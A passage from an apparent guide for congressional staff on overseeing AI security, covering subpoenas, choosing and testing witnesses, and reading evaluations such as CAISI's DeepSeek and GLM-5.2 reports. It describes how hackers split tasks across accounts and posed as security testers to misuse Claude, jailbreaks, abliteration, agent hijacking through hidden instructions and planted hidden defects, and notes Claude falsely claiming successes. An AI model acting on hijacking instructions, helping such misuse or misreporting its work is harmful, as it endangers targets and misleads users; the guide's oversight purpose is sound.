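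Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The only others present were the chairs and ranking members of the Foreign Affairs and China committees, one lawyer from each committee, and Huang's own team. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

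Mast said that the answers he heard most often on 1 December were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, though he didn't specify that they were Nvidia's. In May 2025 Huang had publicly said there was no evidence of diversion, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Dan Traficonte, who studies US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, thought the testimony was careful rather than disingenuous.

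Questioning Teter separately let the committees check Huang's answers. Moolenaar said the two witnesses' answers conflicted on chip diversion and security policy. For example, Huang said he took his own laptop and phone to China, while Teter said he took loaned devices as standard practice, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Showed 'Disregard' for National Security, Endangered US AI Lead*. These are lawmakers' accounts, and the committees had not released Huang's transcript when CBS News compared his statements. A long interview can yield little if the witness doesn't remember, so committees should try to get the sales records and emails first and show them to the witness.

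### New York City's subpoena

The New York City Council used both invitations and a subpoena for its AI hearing on 5 October 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public'* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath. The Council subpoenaed Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, which was Speaker Julie Menin's first use of that power, according to Tissera (2026) in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*. The company replied that it wanted to work with the city but did not attend. CBS News reported in *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* that the city then pursued legal action.

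Four companies came voluntarily, and the one under subpoena did not attend. But a company that comes voluntarily usually chooses its own witness. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. When Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk, Dwyer said she didn't know and that no meaningful chance of catastrophe was acceptable, according to Dugan of the Wall Street Journal. When asked about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents, she said she had not been involved in the decision.

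Congress has had mixed results with invitations. Companies cooperated with the joint House inquiry into Chinese models, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to appear in the Hugging Face inquiry. If a committee needs to hear from the person who made a decision, it should ask for that person by name and be ready to issue a subpoena.

### What a committee may ask

Companies can challenge a subpoena by arguing that it serves no legislative purpose, but they rarely succeed. In *McGrain v. Daugherty*, the Senate wanted testimony from the Attorney General's brother, a private citizen, while investigating why the Attorney General had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal. The Supreme Court presumed that the senators wanted information to help them legislate, rejecting a lower court's view that they were really putting the Attorney General on trial. Courts have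 since been reluctant to examine members' motives.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) gives witnesses more protection. John Watkins, a union organiser, answered a House committee's questions about himself but refused to name people he believed had left the Communist movement. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject under investigation. It also said that Congress is not a law enforcement or trial agency.

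A committee should therefore put its subject in writing and explain how any disputed question bears on it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying at the public hearing that the main questions were about how Huang had put national security at risk for profit, not about whom he had slept with. The only part of his private life relevant to export controls is his contact with a suspected intelligence agent.

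*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set a stricter test for a President's personal papers. Courts must consider:

- whether Congress could get the information elsewhere
- whether the subpoena is broader than necessary
- how well Congress has shown its legislative purpose
- how heavily the subpoena would burden the President.

The subpoenas in that case went to President Trump's banks and accountants, so a committee can't avoid the test by asking someone else for his papers. It is less clear whether the test covers a company's own messages to a President. Huang told the House committees that he had regularly deleted his correspondence, including with Trump, and promised to preserve it from then on. A request for messages about chip licences would be easier to defend than one for every message between the two men.

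### False answers, trade secrets and classified material

Lying to a committee's investigation can bring up to five years in prison. So can perjury, which requires an oath, and corruptly obstructing a committee's inquiry, for instance by destroying records. But the false-statements law probably doesn't cover a reply to a senator who writes alone, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that a witness who claimed not to remember actually remembered. Committees also sometimes take testimony with too few members present. Co-Equal, a group that advises congressional staff on oversight, warns that the lack of a proper quorum can undermine later penalties for contempt or perjury. The China committee needs two members present to take testimony.

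A company can't refuse a congressional subpoena merely because the answer contains a trade secret. Claims of attorney-client privilege are also weaker than in court. Under the China committee's rules, the chair decides them, subject to appeal to the committee. Companies can't invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, though individuals can.

In practice, lawyers negotiate how a committee gets access to a company's documents. Staff might read a document at the company's office, or accept a copy without customers' names. Companies have good reason to ask for such terms, because a committee can publish what it obtains and the Constitution generally protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in official proceedings. A committee should not ask for model weights or working attack code. It can usually answer its questions from logs and test reports, and holding the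 weights would make it another target for thieves.

Members of Congress do not need security clearances to see classified material, but their staff do, and the executive branch largely controls who sees a particular secret. The intelligence committees have secure rooms, cleared staff and regular contact with the agencies, so they are the natural place to ask which foreign intelligence service took a model. But members often can't repeat the answer in public. A developer's own logs are rarely classified, and another committee can request them directly.

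### What minority members can and can't compel

Minority members can't issue a subpoena on their own. Under the China committee's rules, they can call at least one witness to a hearing, and a second if the chair selects more than two. They can also send written questions within a week of the hearing and add dissenting views to a report. A witness who ignores their questions faces no penalty unless the majority acts.

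Minority members can move for a subpoena at a committee meeting, but they need votes from some majority members to pass it. In July 2025, Democrats on a House Oversight subcommittee secured a subpoena for the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein because three Republicans joined them. Federal law also lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, request information from an executive agency. The law does not cover private companies, and administrations have disputed whether members can enforce it in court.

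Just before Huang's interview, Jim Himes, the ranking Democrat on House Intelligence, said that Crawford had excluded their own committee from the session. Himes couldn't reverse the decision, so he promised the committee would pursue the matter the following year.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

When the 120th Congress convenes on 3 January, Democrats will take over the committees with larger majorities than the first counts showed. By late November they had won 258 House seats, with four races still open, according to The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026). They will have 56 senators, including two independents, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026).

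Legally, the House starts again every two years, so its outstanding subpoenas lapse and its committees must organise and adopt rules before issuing new ones. The House Oversight Committee had to reissue its *Mazars* subpoena in 2021 for this reason. The Office of Speaker Johnson (2025) announced the China committee's continuation only for the 119th Congress, so the committee will end unless the House re-creates it. The Senate is a continuing body because only about a third of its seats are up for election at a time. Its subpoenas remain in force, although a new majority may choose not to pursue them.

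The House keeps the evidence it has collected, so Meeks can build on Huang's transcript in the further public hearings he plans. Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of House Oversight, has sent 12 letters asking Trump's relatives, aides and allies to preserve documents, according to Reuters' *Trump tightens control over government information as Democrats prepare investigations*. Incoming chairs could send similar letters to AI developers now. These letters don't have the force of subpoenas, but they make it harder for a recipient to claim later that it deleted records innocently.

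Trump has prepared for the change too. An executive order he signed on 20 November requires federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications the administration considers privileged or risk losing their contracts, as The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) explains. Separately, the White House has directed agencies to get its approval before employees agree to testify.

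Many leading AI developers are federal contractors. The order probably does not cover questions about how a company guards its weights, but it may cover questions about what the company told the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* cites three law firms that agree the order does not override Congress's subpoena or contempt powers. One firm warns that the order could still delay investigations because it sets no deadline for the White House's review. Some contractors may prefer a subpoena to a request because they can tell the White House that the law requires an answer.

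### A theft of weights, worked through

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a developer tells the FBI that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. Any member of Congress can call the company that afternoon, but it would be more useful for the chair and ranking member of the House Homeland Security Committee to send a letter that day asking the company to preserve its access logs, staff messages and security alerts. The letter should not ask for details of the weakness the thief used, because other thieves might still be able to use it.

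By the end of the week, staff could get a closed briefing from the company's head of security. They should ask when the copying began, how many people had access, how the company noticed and whether the thief could still get in. The intelligence committees can meanwhile ask the FBI and the National Security Agency whether a foreign state was responsible. Congress can question the company while a criminal case is open, but staff should check with prosecutors before approaching a suspect or publishing evidence.

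The chair could then send detailed questions and ask for answers by Friday 18 December. Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking would ask the Commerce Department whether export controls covered the model, and the science committee would ask what government testers knew about its abilities. If each committee keeps to its own subject, the security team has more time to deal with the theft.

Judging by the Nvidia timetable, transcribed interviews would probably have to wait until January. If the company stalled before then, a House chair could sign a subpoena within a day, but it would lapse on 3 January, perhaps before the company had produced any documents. A subpoena from the Senate Homeland Security Committee would remain in force in the new year, but the committee's Republican chair would have to act in December, and the incoming Democratic chair would have to want the answers too.

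## Choosing witnesses and testing what they say

A committee should work out which facts it needs before it decides whom to invite, because a subpoena can compel people to attend a hearing but can't ensure that they know the answers. After a theft of model weights, the engineer who read the access logs can say when the copying began, and the chief executive can say who approved the security budget. A professor can explain why stolen weights matter but probably knows nothing about this theft.

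### What each kind of witness can know

| Witness | What they can know first-hand | Interest to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, logs, customer accounts and internal decisions | Avoiding liability and costly rules, or winning rules that burden rivals |
| Security firm | Attacks on its customers and the methods used | Selling protection against the threat it describes |
| Independent evaluator | How a model behaved in a particular test | Keeping the access that developers grant, and getting money for more testing |
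| Academic | Research methods and whether results support a conclusion | Grants, reputation and sometimes consulting work |
| Former employee | What the company did until they left | Shares, a dispute with the company or a confidentiality agreement |
| Civil-liberties group | Surveillance law, court cases and complaints from the public | Advancing the cause its donors support |
| Think tank | Policy history, law and what insiders say in interviews | Donors, political allies and future government jobs |
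| Agency official | What the agency knew and did | Defending the administration and the agency's budget |

A witness's stake in an issue is a reason to check their claims, but not to dismiss them, because that witness may be the only one with the facts. It helps when such witnesses separate what they observed from what they inferred. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) reported that Google's threat intelligence group, which she runs, had confirmed one case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. She then wrote that Google could infer that foreign states were doing similar research, and that it expected other such exploits to be in use already. A committee can report the confirmed case as a finding, but the other two claims are Google's judgments.

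Jack Cable, who testified alongside Joyce at a House hearing on 4 June 2026, runs Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code. He asked Congress to require security guardrails on the AI coding tools used by federal agencies and contractors, which would be good for his business. He also cited Corridor's own findings that 13 percent of the code changes made by AI agents had vulnerabilities and that better instructions for the agents cut vulnerabilities by 60 percent. Staff would need to see how Corridor got these figures before relying on them. But Cable also volunteered evidence that complicated his warnings. He noted in his written testimony that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that it attributed to Anthropic's Mythos model, while the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program, reported only one new vulnerability.

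Former employees can describe things that a company would rather keep private. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. A committee could check his claim against old access records. Because Saunders had left, he was less able to say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

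Agency officials normally speak for the administration. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, reviews their written testimony in advance and can require changes to anything that conflicts with the President's policy. An official with doubts may have to leave them out. Members can ask for the official's personal opinion, but requesting the original test report or warning may be more useful because it was written before anyone was preparing for a hearing.

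### How the parties divide a panel

The majority's staff choose most of the witnesses, and the minority's staff usually choose one, so a House panel of four often splits three to one. The number of witnesses on each side is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

The same problem affects claims about what past witnesses agreed on. At the June hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said he had asked every cybersecurity panel for over a year whether selling advanced AI chips to China was a good idea, and nobody had said yes (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). But neither that panel nor the one in December 2025 included Nvidia or the Commerce Department, which would be the most likely to defend the sales.

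The transcript doesn't show which party invited each witness. Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat at the June hearing, put all her questions to Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, which suggests that the Democrats invited him.

### Disclosure forms, written testimony and follow-up questions

House rules require witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure form. They must list any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments related to the hearing that they or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee publishes the forms, if possible at least 24 hours before the hearing. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all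 its committees.

The form has a large gap, because a think tank does not have to list donations from American AI companies. Guariglia voluntarily reported that EFF gets less than 5 percent of its funding from corporate sponsors. Committee staff could ask every witness for a similar figure.

Witnesses also submit written testimony in advance, then usually get five minutes to summarise it. They tend to cut the qualifications first. Cable left the curl result out of his spoken summary. Logan Graham of Anthropic, who testified in December 2025, wrote that during a spying campaign the company's Claude model had often invented passwords or claimed successes it had not achieved. He didn't mention this in his opening statement. Members who prepare from the written testimony can ask about what the witness left out.

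After a hearing, members can send witnesses questions for the record, to be answered in writing. The subcommittee kept the record of its June hearing open for 10 days. Written questions are a good way to get exact figures that a witness didn't have to hand, but members don't always use them well. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the official record of the December hearing, lists written questions from only one member, the Democrat James Walkinshaw. One witness was replying to a letter dated 12 February, eight weeks after the hearing. Walkinshaw asked Royal Hansen of Google how cloud computing could improve security, and Hansen answered with a long description of the merits of Google Cloud. It would have been harder to give a promotional answer if Walkinshaw had asked how many AI-assisted attacks Google had detected and how it counted them.

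### Five panels compared

| Hearing | Who testified | Main claim | Evidence offered | Who or what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Amodei: within two to three years, AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks | A six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts, with sensitive details withheld | Meta or another developer of open models; federal officials |
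| House Science subcommittee on DeepSeek, 8 April 2025 | Adam Thierer, Gregory Allen and Tim Fist from think tanks; Julia Stoyanovich of New York University | Thierer: China had caught up with America surprisingly fast | A series of Chinese model releases in under two months | Any AI developer; federal officials |
| House Homeland Security subcommittees, 17 December 2025 | Logan Graham of Anthropic; Royal Hansen of Google; Eddy Zervigon of Quantum XChange; Michael Coates, a venture capitalist | Graham: Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign | Anthropic's investigation of its own service | Federal investigators; an outside expert who had examined the logs |
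| House Select Committee on China, 16 April 2026 | Witnesses included Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute | Mahmood: insiders believe foreign states regularly steal model weights | A consultancy's report that relied on unnamed employees | A named witness with direct knowledge of a theft |
| House Homeland Security subcommittee, 4 June 2026 | Sandra Joyce of Google; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum; Jack Cable; Matthew Guariglia | Joyce, Meserole and Cable: AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale | Google's threat reports, Corridor's customer data and published tests | CISA; an independent evaluator |

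The Senate hearing took place seven weeks after Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak. Meta was not on the panel, where it could have answered their questions about the leak in person.

The DeepSeek panel was better suited to discussing policy than to establishing what DeepSeek's models did. Representative Jay Obernolte, the chair, said in his opening statement that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party a backdoor to users' data (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). Members don't make opening statements under oath, and nobody questions them afterwards, so a claim like this still needs evidence from a witness. Obernolte also cited a safety evaluation of DeepSeek's model, which the transcript attributes to "philanthropic", apparently a mishearing of Anthropic. Errors like this are a good reason to check the video before quoting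 a hearing.

Thierer was unusually open about a mistake. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about China surprising it with a powerful AI system. Committees could ask other witnesses who make predictions how their earlier predictions turned out.

No one from CISA was on the June panel, even though the chair, Andy Ogles, said the agency's role in a new executive order would be a central oversight question for the subcommittee. The full committee had questioned a cabinet secretary the day before, but that does not replace testimony from the people who will do the work.

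The same subcommittee plans another hearing for 10 December 2026, on encryption risks and readiness for a major AI incident. As of 4 December it had not yet met. House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses:

- Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos
- Stacy O'Mara of the cybersecurity company Armadin
- Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group
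- Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

Lee and Bolton should be able to explain how an attack could affect power or water systems. But the panel includes no AI developer or federal official, so members may struggle to find out whether the government is ready.

### Research on who testifies

In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected data on more than 750,000 witnesses at congressional hearings on all subjects from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they choose, and that different kinds of witness provide different amounts of analytical information. Their data ends before Congress began holding frequent hearings on AI security.

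The three House hearings of April 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 had 12 witnesses in total. Seven came from companies, an investment firm or an industry-supported group, three from think tanks, one from a university and one from a civil-liberties group. None was a serving federal official or worked for an independent testing organisation, and these may be gaps in the testimony. Three hearings are too few to show a general bias, and committees also learn from private briefings, but the public record from these hearings depends heavily on companies' accounts of their own work.

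### The espionage report that led to a hearing

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Less than two weeks later the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Amodei to testify, citing the report. It also invited the chief executives of Google Cloud and Quantum XChange, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

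Of the three chief executives, only Zervigon of Quantum XChange came. Google sent Hansen, a vice president for security engineering, and Anthropic sent Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Hansen and Graham could probably answer technical questions better than their chief executives. But in its letter, the committee credited the discovery to Anthropic's threat intelligence team, not Graham's, so members needed to ask him which parts of the investigation he had seen for himself.

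Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The hackers gave Claude their targets and told it the work was legitimate security testing. They divided the work among many accounts so that each task looked harmless. Claude searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, and in a few cases the hackers used it to break in and extract data. In the 10 days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities.

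Anthropic could see much of this in its own logs, but the size of Claude's contribution is less clear. In his written testimony, Graham said Anthropic had observed that Claude automated about 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks. In his opening statement, he called this figure an estimate of the work that had previously required humans. These measures could differ greatly: if Claude ran 900 quick scans and people made 100 difficult decisions, Claude did 90 percent of the tasks but perhaps much less of the skilled work. Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a 10-person team, and members could ask how Anthropic arrived at that.

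Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers were working for China. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the hackers used to hide their identity, their choice of targets, and hours of activity that matched the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The hours are weak evidence on their own because other hackers could imitate them. The network evidence may be much stronger, but Graham gave few details in public. The FBI or the National Security Agency could tell a committee in a classified briefing whether they agree with Anthropic.

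Graham also asked Congress to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He argued that the restrictions had forced the hackers to use an American model, which let Anthropic catch them. This is plausible, but Anthropic can't tell from its logs why the hackers chose Claude, and the restrictions also hold back its Chinese competitors. He also requested permanent legal authority for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and better ways for companies and agencies to share threat information.

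IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* says members focused on Anthropic's report during the hearing. Coates also relied on that report, so the panel appeared to have two sources for the story when it had one. He wrote that the hackers had attacked targets "across the United States", while Graham's testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may have been American, but members would have needed to ask to find out.

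Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) reports that Josh Brecheen, one of the two chairs, called the hearing "an exploratory exercise" for members who aren't experts. That makes it more important to have a witness who can challenge a company's account. An outside investigator who had seen the logs would have been ideal. Failing that, a specialist in tracing cyberattacks could have told members which of Anthropic's claims needed more evidence.

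### Do American models need the same scrutiny?

At the June hearing, Ogles asked whether companies should check where an AI model came from, as they do with other software, and what they should ask before letting a Chinese model into the systems their programmers use. Nobody gave him a list of questions. Instead, Joyce said criminals could already do harm with existing models, Meserole wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones, and Cable wanted better American open-weight models.

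Guariglia urged the subcommittee to think about American models "in the same vein" as Chinese ones. He said that without stronger privacy and surveillance laws, models from either country could threaten Americans' civil liberties.

Guariglia's best evidence was about surveillance. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collects foreigners' communications from American companies, including their messages to and from Americans. Guariglia said the FBI could search these messages without a warrant, and that AI would make it much easier to sift through them. He was right about the warrant but went too far in suggesting that the FBI faced no restrictions. A 2024 law required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans' information.

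This supports stricter rules on government surveillance, whichever country's model an agency uses. It doesn't show that American and Chinese models are equally risky for a software company, and Guariglia didn't compare any specific models.

Ogles worried about a different risk, that a foreign government could influence the software American companies build. His concern is reasonable because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. But in his opening statement he mentioned censorship and "uncertain security" without giving an example of a Chinese model that had put a hidden flaw into an American product. Using a Chinese model also doesn't necessarily send users' data to China, since a company can download the model and run it on its own computers.

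Cable's written testimony included better evidence that American models need checking too. He cited a test in which about a third of the code written by the best coding models had security or correctness problems. A company that checked only code from Chinese models could miss the same kinds of mistakes in code from American ones.

Guariglia was right that American models need scrutiny, but he did not show that they need exactly the same scrutiny as Chinese ones. Companies could deal with both his concern and Ogles's by asking any supplier:

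- Who made the model, and which other models did they build it from?
- Where does our data go when we use it?
- Who can change the model after we install it?
- Who has tested the code it writes, and what did they find?

Other witnesses had already suggested parts of this. In written testimony, Joyce called for transparency about a model's origins and training data. In December, Coates had proposed that software contracts disclose which AI models a product contains and where they came from.

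Members should also be careful about using Guariglia's argument to support mandatory approval of new models. In his written testimony, he opposed government limits on which models companies may release and said the government should secure its own systems instead.

### Questions for any witness

A witness who admits not knowing something can save a committee time. Ramirez asked Guariglia who would be legally responsible if an AI system mistakenly shut down part of a city's water supply, and he said he didn't know. Meserole declined to discuss a national strategy for open-weight models because his group mainly works on safety and security. The subcommittee could then ask a liability lawyer and an economist these questions.

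Meserole's testimony also shows how a witness can mix observations, inferences and requests. He said that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from discussing how to counter distillation. He could know this directly. He then said that the gap between American and foreign models had shrunk to about four to six months, and that he thought distillation was part of the reason, which was an inference. He also requested clearer antitrust guidance, which would benefit the companies that support his group.

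To find out what a witness observed, members can ask:

- Did you see this yourself? If not, who told you?
- What record would confirm it, and can our staff see it?
- When did you last have access to that information?

To test an inference:

- What did you measure, and what did you estimate?
- What other explanations did you consider?
- Has anyone without a stake in the answer checked it?
- If this is a prediction, when should it come true, and what would show that you were wrong?

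To find out what a witness wants:

- What do you want Congress to do?
- Would your employer or its funders benefit?
- Would you support the same rule if it applied to your own organisation?
- Which expert disagrees with you most, and should we invite them?

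## Reading the technical evidence

Witnesses often support a claim about AI security with a test result that few members have read. Committee staff should get the original report, because the result usually supports a narrower claim than the witness makes. For example, a witness could easily say that a model can break into any company when the test showed only that it finished a simulated attack.

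### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation | How named models did on the same tasks under stated conditions | It covers only the abilities tested, and political leaders may overstate it |
| Developer's system card | What the company tested before release and what it found | The company chooses the tests and what to publish |
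| Independent test | Whether an outsider gets a similar result | The tester may need the developer's permission or sell related services |
| Live demonstration | That something can happen at least once | Members can't tell how often it happens or whether the answers are correct |
| Classified briefing | Details that would help an attacker or expose an intelligence source | Outsiders can't check it, and members often can't repeat it |
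| Agency advisory | What the agencies believe is happening and how they want people to respond | The supporting evidence may stay secret |
| Government Accountability Office report | Whether agencies did what the law and their own plans required | Audits take months, and the auditors seldom test models themselves |
| Congressional Research Service report | The law, the history and the published evidence in one place | The analysts rely on other people's tests |

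A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It may be the only detailed public record of a model that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview filled 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it wasn't also selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Even a long list of scores can hide an important difference between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were too easy for both models. Harder tests later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

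Independent evaluators can examine incidents as well as models, as the nonprofit METR did after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Committees can also combine evidence from different sources. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee used companies' internal evaluation records, classified briefings, private roundtables and published research in their joint inquiry into Chinese models. Staff should check whether such sources are separate, since an agency's warning and a company's briefing may both come from the same company's logs.

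### Four claims that need different tests

A model can be capable, easy to misuse, censored or secretly defective. Any of these can be true without the others, but people in Washington often treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

Capability is what a model can do at its best. Testers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They often switch off some safeguards first so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities. Hacking skills are useful to defenders as well as attackers, so a high score on a hacking benchmark doesn't show by itself that a release does more harm than good.

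To measure how easily someone could get harmful help from a model, testers send it harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Then they try jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past the refusals. Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove the refusals altogether, which engineers call abliteration.

An outsider can also make an AI agent act against its user by hiding instructions in an email or document the agent reads. This is agent hijacking, and testers measure it separately because the user has done nothing wrong.

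A censored model avoids or slants certain political subjects. This matters a great deal to someone who uses the model for news or research, but it is weak evidence of whether the model writes safe software.

A hidden defect is a harmful behaviour that somebody planted in a model and that appears only under particular conditions. For example, a model might write sound code for most customers and flawed code for one. Ordinary tests can miss the defect because the testers don't know what triggers it. The two House committees warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The warning is a good reason to develop better tests, but it isn't evidence that any particular model has a defect.

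Representative Obernolte's claim that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party a backdoor to users' data concerned where the service sends data. Investigators would test it by examining the app's network traffic and the company's legal duties.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study leading Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. These were the main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

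- Capability: the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Misuse: with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
- Hijacking: agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions.
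- Censorship: DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

NIST's list of key findings did not include a hidden defect. The capability gap varied by subject. The American models led only slightly in mathematics and in questions on science and general knowledge, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

CAISI also said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Cybernews pointed out that this claim relied on comparing one large DeepSeek model, V3.1, with GPT-5-mini, which cost 35 percent less on average. CAISI reasonably chose the pair because they performed at a similar level, but the result shows only that one American model was cheaper than one DeepSeek model.

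Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made stronger claims than his department's testers. In the announcement, he said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI said that the security problems and censorship "may pose a risk". A committee should quote the evaluation and treat the secretary's comments as the administration's opinion.

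### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the argument over the gap

In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American leaders overall and closest to GPT-5. DeepSeek had claimed that it roughly matched the newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. The 2025 finding on price therefore no longer held, and a member who quoted it in mid-2026 would have misled the committee.

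CAISI also found that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it fairly steady. The choice of tests may explain much of this disagreement. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers can train on published questions, sometimes unintentionally.

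### GLM-5.2 in detail

CAISI's most detailed recent report is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released the model's weights on 16 June. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (public) | Build attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
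| CTF-Archive Diamond (public) | Solve difficult security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Its training data may have included some of the public problems, or the public test may be too easy to separate the best models. Either way, a committee that saw only the public scores could greatly underestimate the gap between the two models.

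CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its results on safeguards were mixed:

- It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It never refused during 10 exploit-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate.
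- None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI's automated search for tailored attacks had more trouble with it than with other open-weight models, but less than with American closed ones.

The last result is quite different from DeepSeek's in 2025, so neither report supports the general conclusion that Chinese models are easy to hijack. CAISI describes no tests for censorship or hidden defects.

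The results also depend on the test conditions. For the capability tests, CAISI turned off the American companies' system-level safeguards, such as filters on the service, so those versions were less restricted than the ones the public can use. For the safeguard tests, it turned them back on but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without adding any filters. This fairly represents what a user gets by downloading the model. Adding filters might improve the safeguard results, and abliterating the model would worsen them. CAISI did not test an abliterated version and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

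### How a score becomes a gap in months

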